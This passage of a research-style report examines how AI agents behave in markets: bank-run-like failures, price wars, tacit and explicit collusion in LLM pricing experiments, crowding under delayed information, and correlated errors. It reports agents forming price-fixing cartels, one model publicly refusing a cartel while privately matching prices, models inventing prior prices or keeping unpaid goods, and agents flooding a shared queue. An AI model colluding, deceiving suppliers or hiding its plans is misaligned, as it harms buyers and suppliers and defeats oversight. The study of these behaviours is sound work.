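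They also varied the links between the banks, running each setting 20 times. First Republic never failed when they switched off every channel that could spread fear. It failed in 20% of runs when the banks only shared some depositors, in 65% when depositors within each bank were also connected, and in 85% when news of the first bank's trouble spread as well.

The language model contributed little to these results. Its instructions said that depositors were more likely to withdraw if their neighbours were worried or many people had just withdrawn, so much of the contagion in the study came from the instructions. Replacing the model with a simple formula gave the same overall pattern. A separate comparison with a laboratory experiment on people is better evidence that the model can imitate depositors. As a bank became more vulnerable, both the model and the people moved towards a safer bank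 and withdrew early more often, but the model's choices varied less.

Reassurance may help too. In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, simulated depositors saw a viral post about a bank in trouble, followed by different messages. Direct, personal and strongly reassuring messages from the bank substantially reduced their intention to withdraw. An agent managing a company's cash might require proof rather than reassurance.

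### When creditors hold promises of work

An agent that has sold promises of future work can also suffer a run. Its slow asset is its capacity to do the work over the coming days. Suppose it has $160 and has sold ten IOUs, each redeemable on demand for one job. It can do a job overnight on its own machines for $10 or immediately on rented ones for $40.

If every holder waits its turn, the ten jobs cost $100. Each holder that insists on immediate delivery adds $30, so the agent, which has $160, can afford at most two such requests. If three holders insist, their jobs cost $120 and the remaining $40 pays for only four of the other seven. If all ten insist, the agent can pay for only four jobs. A holder that expects three others to insist should insist too, even though the agent could have done every job in time if every holder had waited.

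Work differs from money in ways that can make runs better or worse. With three immediate requests, three holders get nothing, whereas in the money example each holder who waited got 0.86. But a company with no records to check has no use for a promise to check records today. It can join the run only if it can demand a refund or pass the IOU to somebody who needs the work. IOUs that holders can exchange for money or any service are therefore easier to run on than IOUs for one specific job.

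The price of extra capacity matters most. At $16 a job, the agent could use its $160 to do all ten immediately, and nobody would need to hurry. An agent that can rent more computing cheaply is therefore much safer than a bank with assets that are hard to sell, unless the agent's principal limits its spending or many other agents need computing at the same time.

IOUs with fixed dates, like the law firm's promise for noon on Friday, are closer to He and Xiong's loans. If the firm usually persuades holders to accept a new IOU when the old one falls due, each holder has to consider whether those whose IOUs fall due later will also accept new ones. A firm with $12 of spare computing a day could then get into trouble without mass withdrawals on any one day.

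Runs between agents could be very fast. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) points out that slow withdrawals give a bank time to sell assets or borrow elsewhere, while fast ones may not. In theoretical work, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) find that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, partly through its speed. Software can present ten claims to an agent within a second, but the agent still needs all night to do the work. The agent can look for a loan just as quickly, but that helps only if a lender can judge within seconds whether the agent is short of time or unable to pay.

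The IMF's remedies for banks include more liquid assets, wider deposit insurance and access to emergency loans from the central bank. To have enough liquid assets, the agent with ten IOUs would need $400 in cash or prepaid computing, most of which would usually sit idle. A platform could instead guarantee the jobs or lend the agent money during a run, but it would have the drawbacks of any guarantor.

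A cheaper solution is to limit immediate deliveries in the contract. If the agent never has to do more than two jobs immediately, the other eight holders can count on getting theirs and have no reason to rush. The limit has to cover the whole set of IOUs. FRAIL's bank limited withdrawals only per round, to 3.75 units, so a run could still ruin it within three rounds.

A limit can't save an agent that has sold more promises than it can keep. If this agent had only $90, it could not finish all ten jobs even if everyone waited, and the limit would only determine which holders lost out. To reassure holders, the agent would have to prove that it has enough money and no hidden IOUs on other platforms.

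## Price wars and price fixing

An agent can also fail because it sells its work too cheaply, even without a run by its creditors. Suppose two agents can each do the same job at a cost of $10, and buyers will pay up to $40. If both charge $40, they share the buyers, but either could win them all by charging $39. The other then has a reason to charge $38, and the undercutting continues until the price reaches $10. At that point, a seller would lose money by charging less and sell nothing by charging more. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In this model, two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost if their goods are identical and every buyer chooses the cheapest. If buyers see some difference between the goods, each seller can charge somewhat more than cost and still keep some customers.

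Real sellers may depart from this outcome in two harmful ways. They may cut prices below cost until they go bankrupt, which leaves their debts unpaid and may leave a single survivor that can charge what it likes. Or they may collude to keep prices high, either by explicit agreement or tacitly, with each seller holding its price because it expects the others to do the same.

Tacit collusion resembles a promise that nobody enforces. Suppose n sellers share a market equally at a high price. One that undercuts slightly takes nearly the whole market's profit for one round, then earns nothing if the others respond by charging cost forever. If δ is again the weight that a seller puts on the next round, holding the price pays when

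δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two sellers therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, and five need at least 0.8. Collusion should be harder with more sellers, and it should unravel if everyone knows which round is the last. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) starts from the folk theorem, a general version of this result under which tacit collusion requires patience. It adds that language models may have learned about oligopoly from textbooks in their training data, so they might collude without being told to.

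### Automated sellers before language models

According to *Institutional AI* (2026), research on collusion by algorithms grew out of work on electronic commerce in the late 1990s, when automated search and repricing began to speed up competition. In *Dynamic Pricing by Software Agents* (2000), Jeffrey Kephart, James Hanson and Amy Greenwald described simulated sellers whose programs produced repeated price wars. The simplest programs set whatever price would earn the most if rivals' prices stayed the same.

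A small example shows how this leads to a cycle. Two sellers each have a cost of $10 per sale and a maximum price of $40. Of 100 buyers, 70 compare prices and 30 are loyal, 15 to each seller. A seller that slightly undercuts a rival charging p dollars earns a profit of about 85(p − 10) dollars, while one that charges $40 and serves only its loyal buyers earns $450. Undercutting is therefore more profitable until the price falls to about $15. One seller then goes back to $40, the other charges $39.99, and the undercutting starts again.

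Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that programs could also learn to avoid price wars. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. Two of them learned to charge more than the competitive price, though they could not communicate. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price, as an economist would expect of colluding sellers.

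Later work disputes how general this is. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites studies in which prices stayed high because the programs had explored too little, without real coordination. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven other learning methods in a market where the seller with the lowest price gets all the sales. After 10 million rounds, prices were near cost in 20 of the 21 markets that excluded a method called UCB. Two UCB programs facing each other kept prices near the maximum.

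Programs that learn only from their own profits also learn slowly. In markets made up of such programs, prices took between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near cost. At one price change a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that language models avoid this delay because they are already trained and take instructions in ordinary language. It discusses an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which sellers run by GPT-4 quickly reached high prices.

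The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from older pricing software. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted it, but not when only one did.

### The Crash

Karten, Crow and Jin, whose Lemon Market tested fraudulent sellers, also built a market called "The Crash" to see whether language models would ruin one another by undercutting. Five firms sell one identical good for 365 simulated days. An average of 30 consumers arrive each day, and each looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. Every day, a firm sees some of its rivals' latest prices and its own last three days of results, then chooses a price and an amount of stock to buy. Its profit r for the day is

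r = P × (units sold) − c × (units bought) − f − τC

Here P is the price, c is the unit cost of $1, f is the daily overhead of $2, C is the firm's cash, and τ is a 5% tax on that cash. Each firm starts with $500. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

If the five firms share the 30 customers equally, each sells six units a day and needs a margin of 33 cents per unit to cover its overhead, so a firm that charges $1.20 eventually goes bankrupt even though it never sells below unit cost. The tax also drains reserves, so a firm that buys and sells nothing loses all of its $500 in 51 days.

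Karten and colleagues ran every setting with three random seeds. With no intervention, and consumers who each compared three firms, the results were:

| Model | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | $1.94 |

Those shares correspond to 13, 10 and 0 of 15 firms. But the outcomes of firms in the same run depend on one another, so there are effectively only three observations per model.

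The Gemini firms cut prices below unit cost until most of them failed, and the survivor then raised its price to more than three times cost. That increase may depend on the experiment's rules, which don't let new firms enter. In a real market, an operator could start a copy of a failed seller within minutes and undercut the survivor.

The Claude firms are harder to interpret. They charged $1.94, which was 61 cents more than they needed to cover their overhead, and strict Bertrand competition would have removed most of that difference. This could be mild tacit collusion, but it wasn't very lucrative. A firm selling six units a day at that price would end up with only about $73 in cash after tax.

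### Why comparing more firms made collapse more likely

Karten and colleagues also varied how many firms each consumer compared. If all five firms charge different prices, this number determines how many of the 30 daily sales each firm gets on average:

| Firm | Consumers see one firm | Three firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third cheapest | 6 | 3 | 0 |
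| Fourth cheapest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A price cut wins no customers when consumers see only one firm, but when they see all five, a cut of one cent can win every customer while the other four firms still have to pay their overhead. Karten and colleagues suggest that firms also compete more aggressively when they see more of their rivals' prices. But the shift in customers alone would make collapse more likely, even if firms saw no more of their rivals' prices than before. Collapse is a particular concern in markets where AI agents do the shopping, since they can compare every seller with almost no effort.

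The proposed remedy was a "stabilising firm", a language model instructed to hold a steady price above its full cost, buy stock cautiously and never cut its price to follow rivals. It also reviewed its best past days before each decision. When consumers saw one firm, three stabilising firms out of five kept bankruptcy rates between 0.13 and 0.20 for all three models. When consumers compared three firms, Gemini's rate fell to 0.07 only when all five were stabilising firms. When consumers compared all five, every model's rate stayed above 0.65 even with five stabilising firms.

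The table suggests why a few stabilising firms can't keep a market from collapsing. If three of them face two undercutters and consumers compare three firms, the undercutters get 27 of the 30 daily sales and the stabilising firms get one each. Even at $2.70, one sale leaves only $1.70, which doesn't cover the overhead, so they slowly go bankrupt despite following their instructions. GPT's bankruptcy rate was higher with three stabilising firms (above 0.80) than with none (0.67), though with three runs per setting this may be chance. Five stabilising firms can also fail when consumers see every price, probably because each chooses its own steady price and the cheapest gets all the sales.

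### Training a model to stabilise prices

Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a stabilising firm. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that score well, and gave the model fewer stabilising partners as it improved. Over 27 rounds of training, market survival rose from 21% to 87%, and the average price settled near $2. The survival rate of ordinary firms in the same market also rose, from zero to 68%, presumably because the trained firms had stopped pushing the price down.

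Each of these markets lasted only 32 days. A firm that started with $500 and did nothing would still have about $65 by then, so surviving 32 days is a much easier test than surviving 365. The opponents were also fixed copies of the original model, so Karten and colleagues did not test whether the trained firms could hold their price against sellers that learned to exploit them.

To compare models across both of their markets, they propose an Economic Alignment Score. It is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1:

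- Stability combines few bankruptcies with steady prices.
- Integrity combines detecting fraudulent sellers with not buying from them.
- Welfare is the market's survival rate.
- Profitability is the agent's profit.

The trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47 before training and the highest of 20 models. Hermes 3 405B, which is 45 times larger, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models did not reliably score higher, as Mistral 7B got 0.57 and Hermes 4 405B got 0.18. The trained model was trained in the same two kinds of market that the score covers, so its lead is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Each component of the score is scaled to the best model in the group, so adding a model can change the other models' scores.

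The more serious problem is that the score doesn't measure what consumers pay. Five firms that agreed to charge $4 forever would have no bankruptcies, perfectly steady prices, full survival and high profits. They could get the highest possible marks on three of the four components.

### Pricing games without bankruptcy

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents had the same wholesale price and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that "wholesale is 10 for all of us" and that a price war would only destroy everyone's margin. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

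The agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, without communicating directly. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. The private agreements are convincing evidence because the agents wrote them down. Matching prices are weaker evidence on their own, since identical sellers in perfect competition would also charge identical prices. Telling collusion from competition requires knowing how far above 10 the prices were, and Anthropic's short account doesn't include them.

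In Lee's experiment, four sellers with slightly different products set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Each earns about 0.08 a round at competitive prices and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts the other three while they charge the monopoly price can earn 0.34 for one round. If the others then compete forever, it gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later round compared with colluding, so collusion is more profitable for a seller whose discount factor δ is above about 0.54.

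Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum, and ran each combination 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini sellers 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24%. GPT sellers captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, which drove buyers away and hurt the sellers as well.

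Mixing models did not reliably break up collusion. Mixed markets that included Gemini had more collusion than the same models had in markets of their own, because Gemini started with the highest prices and the others stayed close. Gemini gained little from this because its rivals priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, it answered only about one in five new undercuts with a price cut of its own. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Investigators therefore could not identify the sellers that profited most by finding the one that had raised the price.

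Bichler and colleagues found that the same kind of model can compete or keep prices high depending on how its operator sets it up. Agents that chose one price every round, after reading all past prices, including their rivals', kept prices high even when the cheapest seller took the whole market. Other agents received summaries and set a range of prices, with a probability for each, for the next 25 rounds. Their prices moved towards cost when they faced copies of themselves. Asking a model for prices less often is cheaper, so some operators may choose the more competitive arrangement just to save money.

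### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs runs a richer test, Vending-Bench Arena, in which models operate competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. The models must find suppliers and negotiate by email as well as set prices. Models have formed cartels in this test since at least February 2026, when Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed one to fix prices.

Price collusion has neither risen nor fallen steadily across later versions of Claude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one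 time in ten.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the newest results. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either. In four games between these three models, GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930.

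Opus 5.5 also made less than Opus 5 when each ran a machine alone ($9,235 against $11,182). Refusing to collude can't explain that gap, because a model running alone has no rivals to collude with. The models did not show the same restraint toward their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented earlier prices to get a discount, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A supplier that gives an agent credit might care more about this behavior than about whether the agent joins a cartel.

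### What decides between collapse and collusion

The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing them can't reveal why one market collapses and another colludes. Sellers in Lee's market have no overhead and don't buy stock in advance, so they couldn't go bankrupt in the way the Crash firms did. The better evidence comes from changing one thing within an experiment:

| Possible cause | Why it could matter | What researchers have tested |
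|---|---|---|
| Costs | Overhead and unsold stock turn low prices into bankruptcies | The Crash kept costs fixed |
| Horizon | Patient sellers have more to lose from a price war | A condition in theory, but fixed in the Crash and in Lee's market |
| What buyers compare | More comparison makes undercutting more rewarding | Tested directly in the Crash, where it increased bankruptcies |
| What sellers see | Rivals' prices make it easier to match or punish them | Bichler and colleagues changed it together with other features |
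| Communication | Sellers can agree on a price | Anthropic's agents agreed on floors with a channel and matched prices without one |
| Model | Models differ in how they open and respond | Tested directly in the Crash and by Lee, with large differences |
| Instructions | A prompt can ask for restraint | Tested with stabilising firms, which helped only in easier markets |

The evidence is strongest for the choice of model, because two experiments found large differences between models in otherwise identical markets. GPT firms undercut one another to ruin in the Crash but priced above the monopoly level in Lee's market. These were different GPT models under different rules, so the results don't support a simple ranking of AI companies.

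Instructions affect collusion less predictably. Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless changes in wording altered how much GPT-4 colluded. Yet according to Lee's description of the experiment in *Institutional AI*, a prompt that prohibited collusion did not reduce it, while an external enforcement mechanism did.

Nobody appears to have varied overhead and patience together in one market of language models. A simple experiment could rerun the Crash with the same models but without the overhead and the tax. If Gemini firms still sold below unit cost, their pricing would be at fault. If they stopped cutting prices just above unit cost, the original bankruptcies would have more to do with firms ignoring their overhead.

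### A price floor or a cartel

A stabilising firm is instructed to keep its price up whatever its rivals do. This is ordinary prudence for one seller acting alone, since a business that sells below cost will eventually fail, but when all five firms do it, the market looks much like one with a cartel. In the stable versions of the Crash, average prices were between 1.45 and 2.69 times unit cost, although firms sharing the market equally could have covered their overhead at 1.33. A trained firm that never follows a price cut also assures its rivals that it will keep its price up, and tacit collusion depends on that assurance.

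Agents can use market stability as an excuse to fix prices. According to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, Fable 5 called price fixing unethical and illegal, then pursued it as "market stabilization". It once publicly refused an invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match the other sellers' prices.

A price floor meant to prevent price wars can be distinguished from price fixing by what the floor depends on. A seller can work out its own full cost without knowing anything about its rivals, and a rule against selling below that cost still lets a more efficient seller charge less. A common price of $2 protects every seller's margin, including the margins of sellers that should lose customers. The cost-based rule is safer for buyers but protects less against collapse, because a firm that charges exactly its full cost has no profit to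 carry it through a bad week.

Legal risk also depends on who sets the price floor. Lee notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement. Anthropic's agents made one in their private channel, but they did not need one to match prices on a public board. According to PYMNTS's *The Antitrust Landscape for Algorithmic Pricing*, US courts have been more receptive to claims about shared pricing recommendations and pooled confidential data than to claims about public information. Five companies that independently told their agents not to sell at a loss would probably face little legal risk. A vendor that sold all five the same stabilising agent, with a target price calculated from their private costs, would face much more.

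A platform could enforce the cost-based rule, so sellers would not need to coordinate. It would have to know each seller's costs and should keep them from the other sellers. In Anthropic's game, the agent that proposed avoiding a price war began by noting that everyone paid the same wholesale price.

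## Late information and agents that act alike

Sellers with the same costs may settle on the same price, and buyers that read the same information may all rush to the same seller. Suppose 1,000 agents buy computing from two equally good providers, A and B, and a public page shows how busy each was ten minutes ago. If A was quiet then, most agents now send their jobs to A. A long queue soon forms, but the page won't show it for another ten minutes, so more agents keep coming. When the queue appears on the page, they all leave for B. Each agent has chosen sensibly given what it could see, yet one provider is overloaded while the other has idle machines.

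Unlike creditors in a run, who try to do what the others are doing, each agent here tries to do the opposite of what the other agents do, but finds out too late what they did.

### A model of delayed reactions

Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg described this kind of crowding mathematically in *The Behavior of Computational Ecologies* (1988). Youssefmir and Huberman (1995), in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, restate the model. Let f be the share of agents using A. Agents reconsider at random moments, at an average rate α, using information that is τ old. Of the agents that reconsider, a share ρ prefers A, and ρ depends on how crowded A was at the time of the information. Then

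df/dt = α[ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)]

The system is in equilibrium when the share that prefers A equals the share already using it. To see whether it stays there, let x be a small deviation from equilibrium. Let s be the steepness of the agents' response, so that one extra percentage point of crowding at A makes s percentage points fewer agents prefer it. Near the equilibrium,

dx/dt = −αs·x(t − τ) − α·x(t)

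The last term always pulls the system back. The term with s pulls it back too if the information is fresh, but if the information is old it can push the wrong way. Exactly at the limit of stability, swings neither grow nor shrink, so x follows a steady wave, cos(ωt). Putting this into the equation and matching the sine and cosine parts gives two conditions:

cos(ωτ) = −1/s

ω = α√(s² − 1)

If s is 1 or less, no such wave exists and the system is stable at any delay. Otherwise it starts to oscillate once the delay exceeds

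τ = arccos(−1/s) / (α√(s² − 1))

With s = 2 and α = 1, the limit is about 1.21. If agents reconsider every ten minutes on average, they need information less than about 12 minutes old.

The steepness depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose each agent prefers A until A's share of the agents passes some personal limit, and that these limits range evenly from 25% to 75%. Each extra percentage point of crowding then puts off 2% of the agents, so s = 2. If the agents are nearly identical, with limits between 45% and 55%, the same point puts off 10% of them. For agents that reconsider every ten minutes, this gives:

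| Range of the agents' limits | Steepness s | Longest stable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 1 | Any |
| 25–75% | 2 | 12.1 minutes |
| 40–60% | 5 | 3.6 minutes |
| 45–55% | 10 | 1.7 minutes |

Agents that reconsider more often need fresher information. If they reconsider every ten seconds instead of every ten minutes, all the limits in the table shrink by a factor of 60, so two-minute-old data that was adequate for most of these groups causes oscillations.

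Beyond the limit, the swings grow until nearly everyone who might move has moved. In the most extreme case, all agents have the same limit of 50% and prefer whichever provider was less busy. A's share then swings between 18% and 82% about every half hour if the agents' information is ten minutes old, but stays between 45% and 55% if it is one minute old. The swings can also become chaotic, never settling into a repeating pattern. This can happen in Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, where a resource gets better as the first users join and worse once it is crowded.

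### Letting agents choose how to react

Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, found a way to stabilize such a system without a central scheduler. Their agents could also switch strategies, and they moved from lower-earning strategies to the ones that had earned the most. This produced a varied population, even though agents weren't rewarded for variety itself.

Youssefmir and Huberman give an example with 100 strategies, each using information of a different age, from 5 to 45 time units. At first, 99% of the agents used the freshest information. By the formula above, the stability limit for this system is only about 0.57 time units, so the agents' choices swung wildly. After the agents had switched strategies for a while, the swings died out.

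Every available delay was far above the limit, so no single strategy could have stabilised the system. The mixture of strategies could, because agents with information of different ages react to the same swing at different times. If one agent's information is half a cycle older than another's, the two move in opposite directions and their effects partly cancel out.

The calm doesn't last in a simulation with 5,000 agents. Once the system has settled, all the strategies earn the same, so differences in earnings no longer keep the mix of strategies stable. The mix drifts at random until it is too uniform to prevent the swings, and they return. Some strategies then earn more than others, which restores the mix. When agents switch strategies more often, these bursts of swings are shorter but more frequent.

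Variety can also make the system less efficient. *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems* compares two ways of adding it. If agents have different built-in preferences for the resources, the system stabilises but settles at the wrong division between them. If switching is instead harder for some agents than for others, the equilibrium stays where it was, at least in the idealised case of infinitely many agents. In the computing example, differences in how much work it takes to move a job would therefore do less harm than arbitrary preferences for A or B.

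### Crowding games played by language models

Economists often study crowding with Brian Arthur's El Farol bar problem. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains, the bar is pleasant only if attendance stays below a threshold, and people use past attendance to decide whether to go. If they all use the same rule and it predicts a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded. In Arthur's version, people use different rules, and attendance fluctuates around the threshold.

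In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language models play this game, with room for one or two of them. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%. Mori and Johnson compare these rates with those for agents that each toss a coin, weighted so that the expected number going equals the capacity. Those agents would exceed the capacity in 26% of rounds with three agents and one place, and in 31% with four agents and two places.

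This comparison is a little unfair to the models, which were told to maximise their own scores, not to prevent overloads. If selfish agents choose independently in these two settings, their equilibrium strategies produce overloads in 50% and about 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did roughly as well as independent selfish players. The larger models did worse, which fits Mori and Johnson's explanation that agents reasoning alike from the same history will act alike. But the runs also differed in ways that weren't controlled, so size may not be the cause.

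The point about randomness applies more generally. Agents can all safely follow the same policy if it is to toss a coin, because the tosses are independent. It is dangerous for agents to reason identically about the same information because their actions are then no longer independent.

Communication may help. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata and colleagues (2025) let 20 agents talk to one another. Mori and Johnson report that the agents formed groups and that attendance fluctuated slightly above the threshold. The agents behaved more like people with social habits than like optimisers.

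Johnson (2026) argues in a follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, that diversity can make crowding worse. Seven agents built on very small, old language models competed for between one and six places. Agents with different models that learned from experience caused more overloads than the simplest "identical" agents when places were scarce, but almost none when places were plentiful.

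The simplest agents, however, were ideal coin-tossers rather than language models, and their chance of going was set to match the capacity. The more relevant comparison is between identical and diverse agents that both learn. When places were scarce, identical learners did worst of all, because all seven could make the same move at once. Johnson's results therefore support randomising, but not giving every agent the same model.

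### Conformity among Claude agents

These games give agents only two options, so some agreement is inevitable. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, agents made the same choice even when they had almost unlimited options. In one experiment, 30 agents had to build a game together, and 18 of them independently created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents asked for a short story on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told a group of agents to each make something impressive, more than half built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. They could have discussed their plans, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

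Agents that make the same choice do more harm when the choice is a bad one than when they merely duplicate a branch name. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 10% chance of accepting a worthless IOU. If they decide independently, about 100 will accept it, and very probably no more than 130. If they are copies that reason identically, there is a 90% chance that none accepts it and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average loss is the same, but a guarantor that had set aside enough for 130 defaults is far more likely to go bankrupt in the second case.

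Two of Anthropic's other examples are less clearly about conformity. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which badly hurt their scores. They may have done this because they think alike, but selfish players who know which round is last all have the same reason to defect in it.

In the other example, agents had to get jobs through a shared queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times per second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Using copies of the same model may have made this worse, since they all found the same tactic. But an agent that asks more often than its rivals gets more places, so agents from different companies could easily do the same. Charging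 for each request would probably do more to prevent this than using a wider range of models.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Fast programs can also destabilise a market when they differ considerably from one another. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that account at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

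At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. At the previous three days' average volume, it would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours. But volume soared, and the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, about five times as fast.

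Some of that volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try not to hold much at any time. They bought from the fund and then traded the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011), in *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, describe the resulting loop, in which sales raised the trading volume and the fund's program responded by selling more.

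The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Over 20,000 trades in some individual shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

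High-frequency traders did not start the crash. Their holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, while long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues find that the high-frequency traders' usual trading pattern did not change significantly as prices fell, but in a 2014 version of the paper, they conclude that these traders contributed to the crash by selling aggressively at key moments to reduce their holdings. Others disagree about the fund's role. The data company Nanex argues that the fund's program never sold directly into buyers' standing orders, but one study found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

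The crash is good evidence that a program can do great damage by following a reasonable-looking rule in unusual conditions, and that the combined effect of several programs can surprise all their owners. It is much weaker evidence about late information or agents that act alike. The fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs had different designs and aims, so they were not copies of one another. Late information did not trigger the crash either. ForexLive (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange published quotes for 1,665 securities at least 5 to 20 seconds late, but the delays began at 2:44 p.m., 12 minutes after the E-mini started falling.

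### How different agents would be in practice

Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and "won't all be Claudes". It still expects them to be much more alike than people facing the same situation. Whether this would matter depends on how much variety a market needs. When mistakes are correlated, extra agents add surprisingly little of it. If the correlation between any two agents' mistakes is c, the share of n agents making a mistake varies as much as it would among

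n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent agents. With a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 agents are equivalent to about ten.

Researchers have measured, mostly with multiple-choice questions, how often models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Both rates are about double what chance would produce, or higher. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

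*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more agreement in a test of legal knowledge. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A law firm that relied on a majority vote of the 15 would therefore have done better to use only the best one, if it could have identified it.

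These percentages leave out the questions that only one model got wrong. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100. Ten of those questions are the same, and the models give the same wrong answer to six of them. They agree on 60% of the questions they both missed, but on only 20% (six of 30) of the questions that at least one of them missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses this second kind of measure. That measure is a better guide to how much a buyer gains by consulting a second company's model.

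Small samples can also exaggerate the similarity. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 hard science questions. The models gave the same answer to between 48% and 63% of the questions, and there were six that all four got wrong. They shared some confident mistakes, but with so few questions, the evidence that this happened more often than chance was not statistically significant.

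Models have good reasons to agree on factual questions, because these have right answers. The evidence of agreement is more mixed for market decisions, which often don't. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early studies in which AI shoppers concentrated on a few popular products and varied less than people do. A new version of a model could also shift the products' market shares substantially, so many agents might change their choices on the day of an update. But Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, found large differences between model families, and between buyers and sellers, in a double auction. Lee also found large differences between companies' models in the pricing experiment.

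Giving copies of one model different characters doesn't reliably stop them from acting alike. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) gave each agent its own demographic background and taste in music, and still observed herding when agents chose songs. This is a limited test of whether different contexts lead agents to act differently, because a real agent may have months of a company's orders, debts and correspondence to work from, which could influence its choices far more than an invented taste in music.

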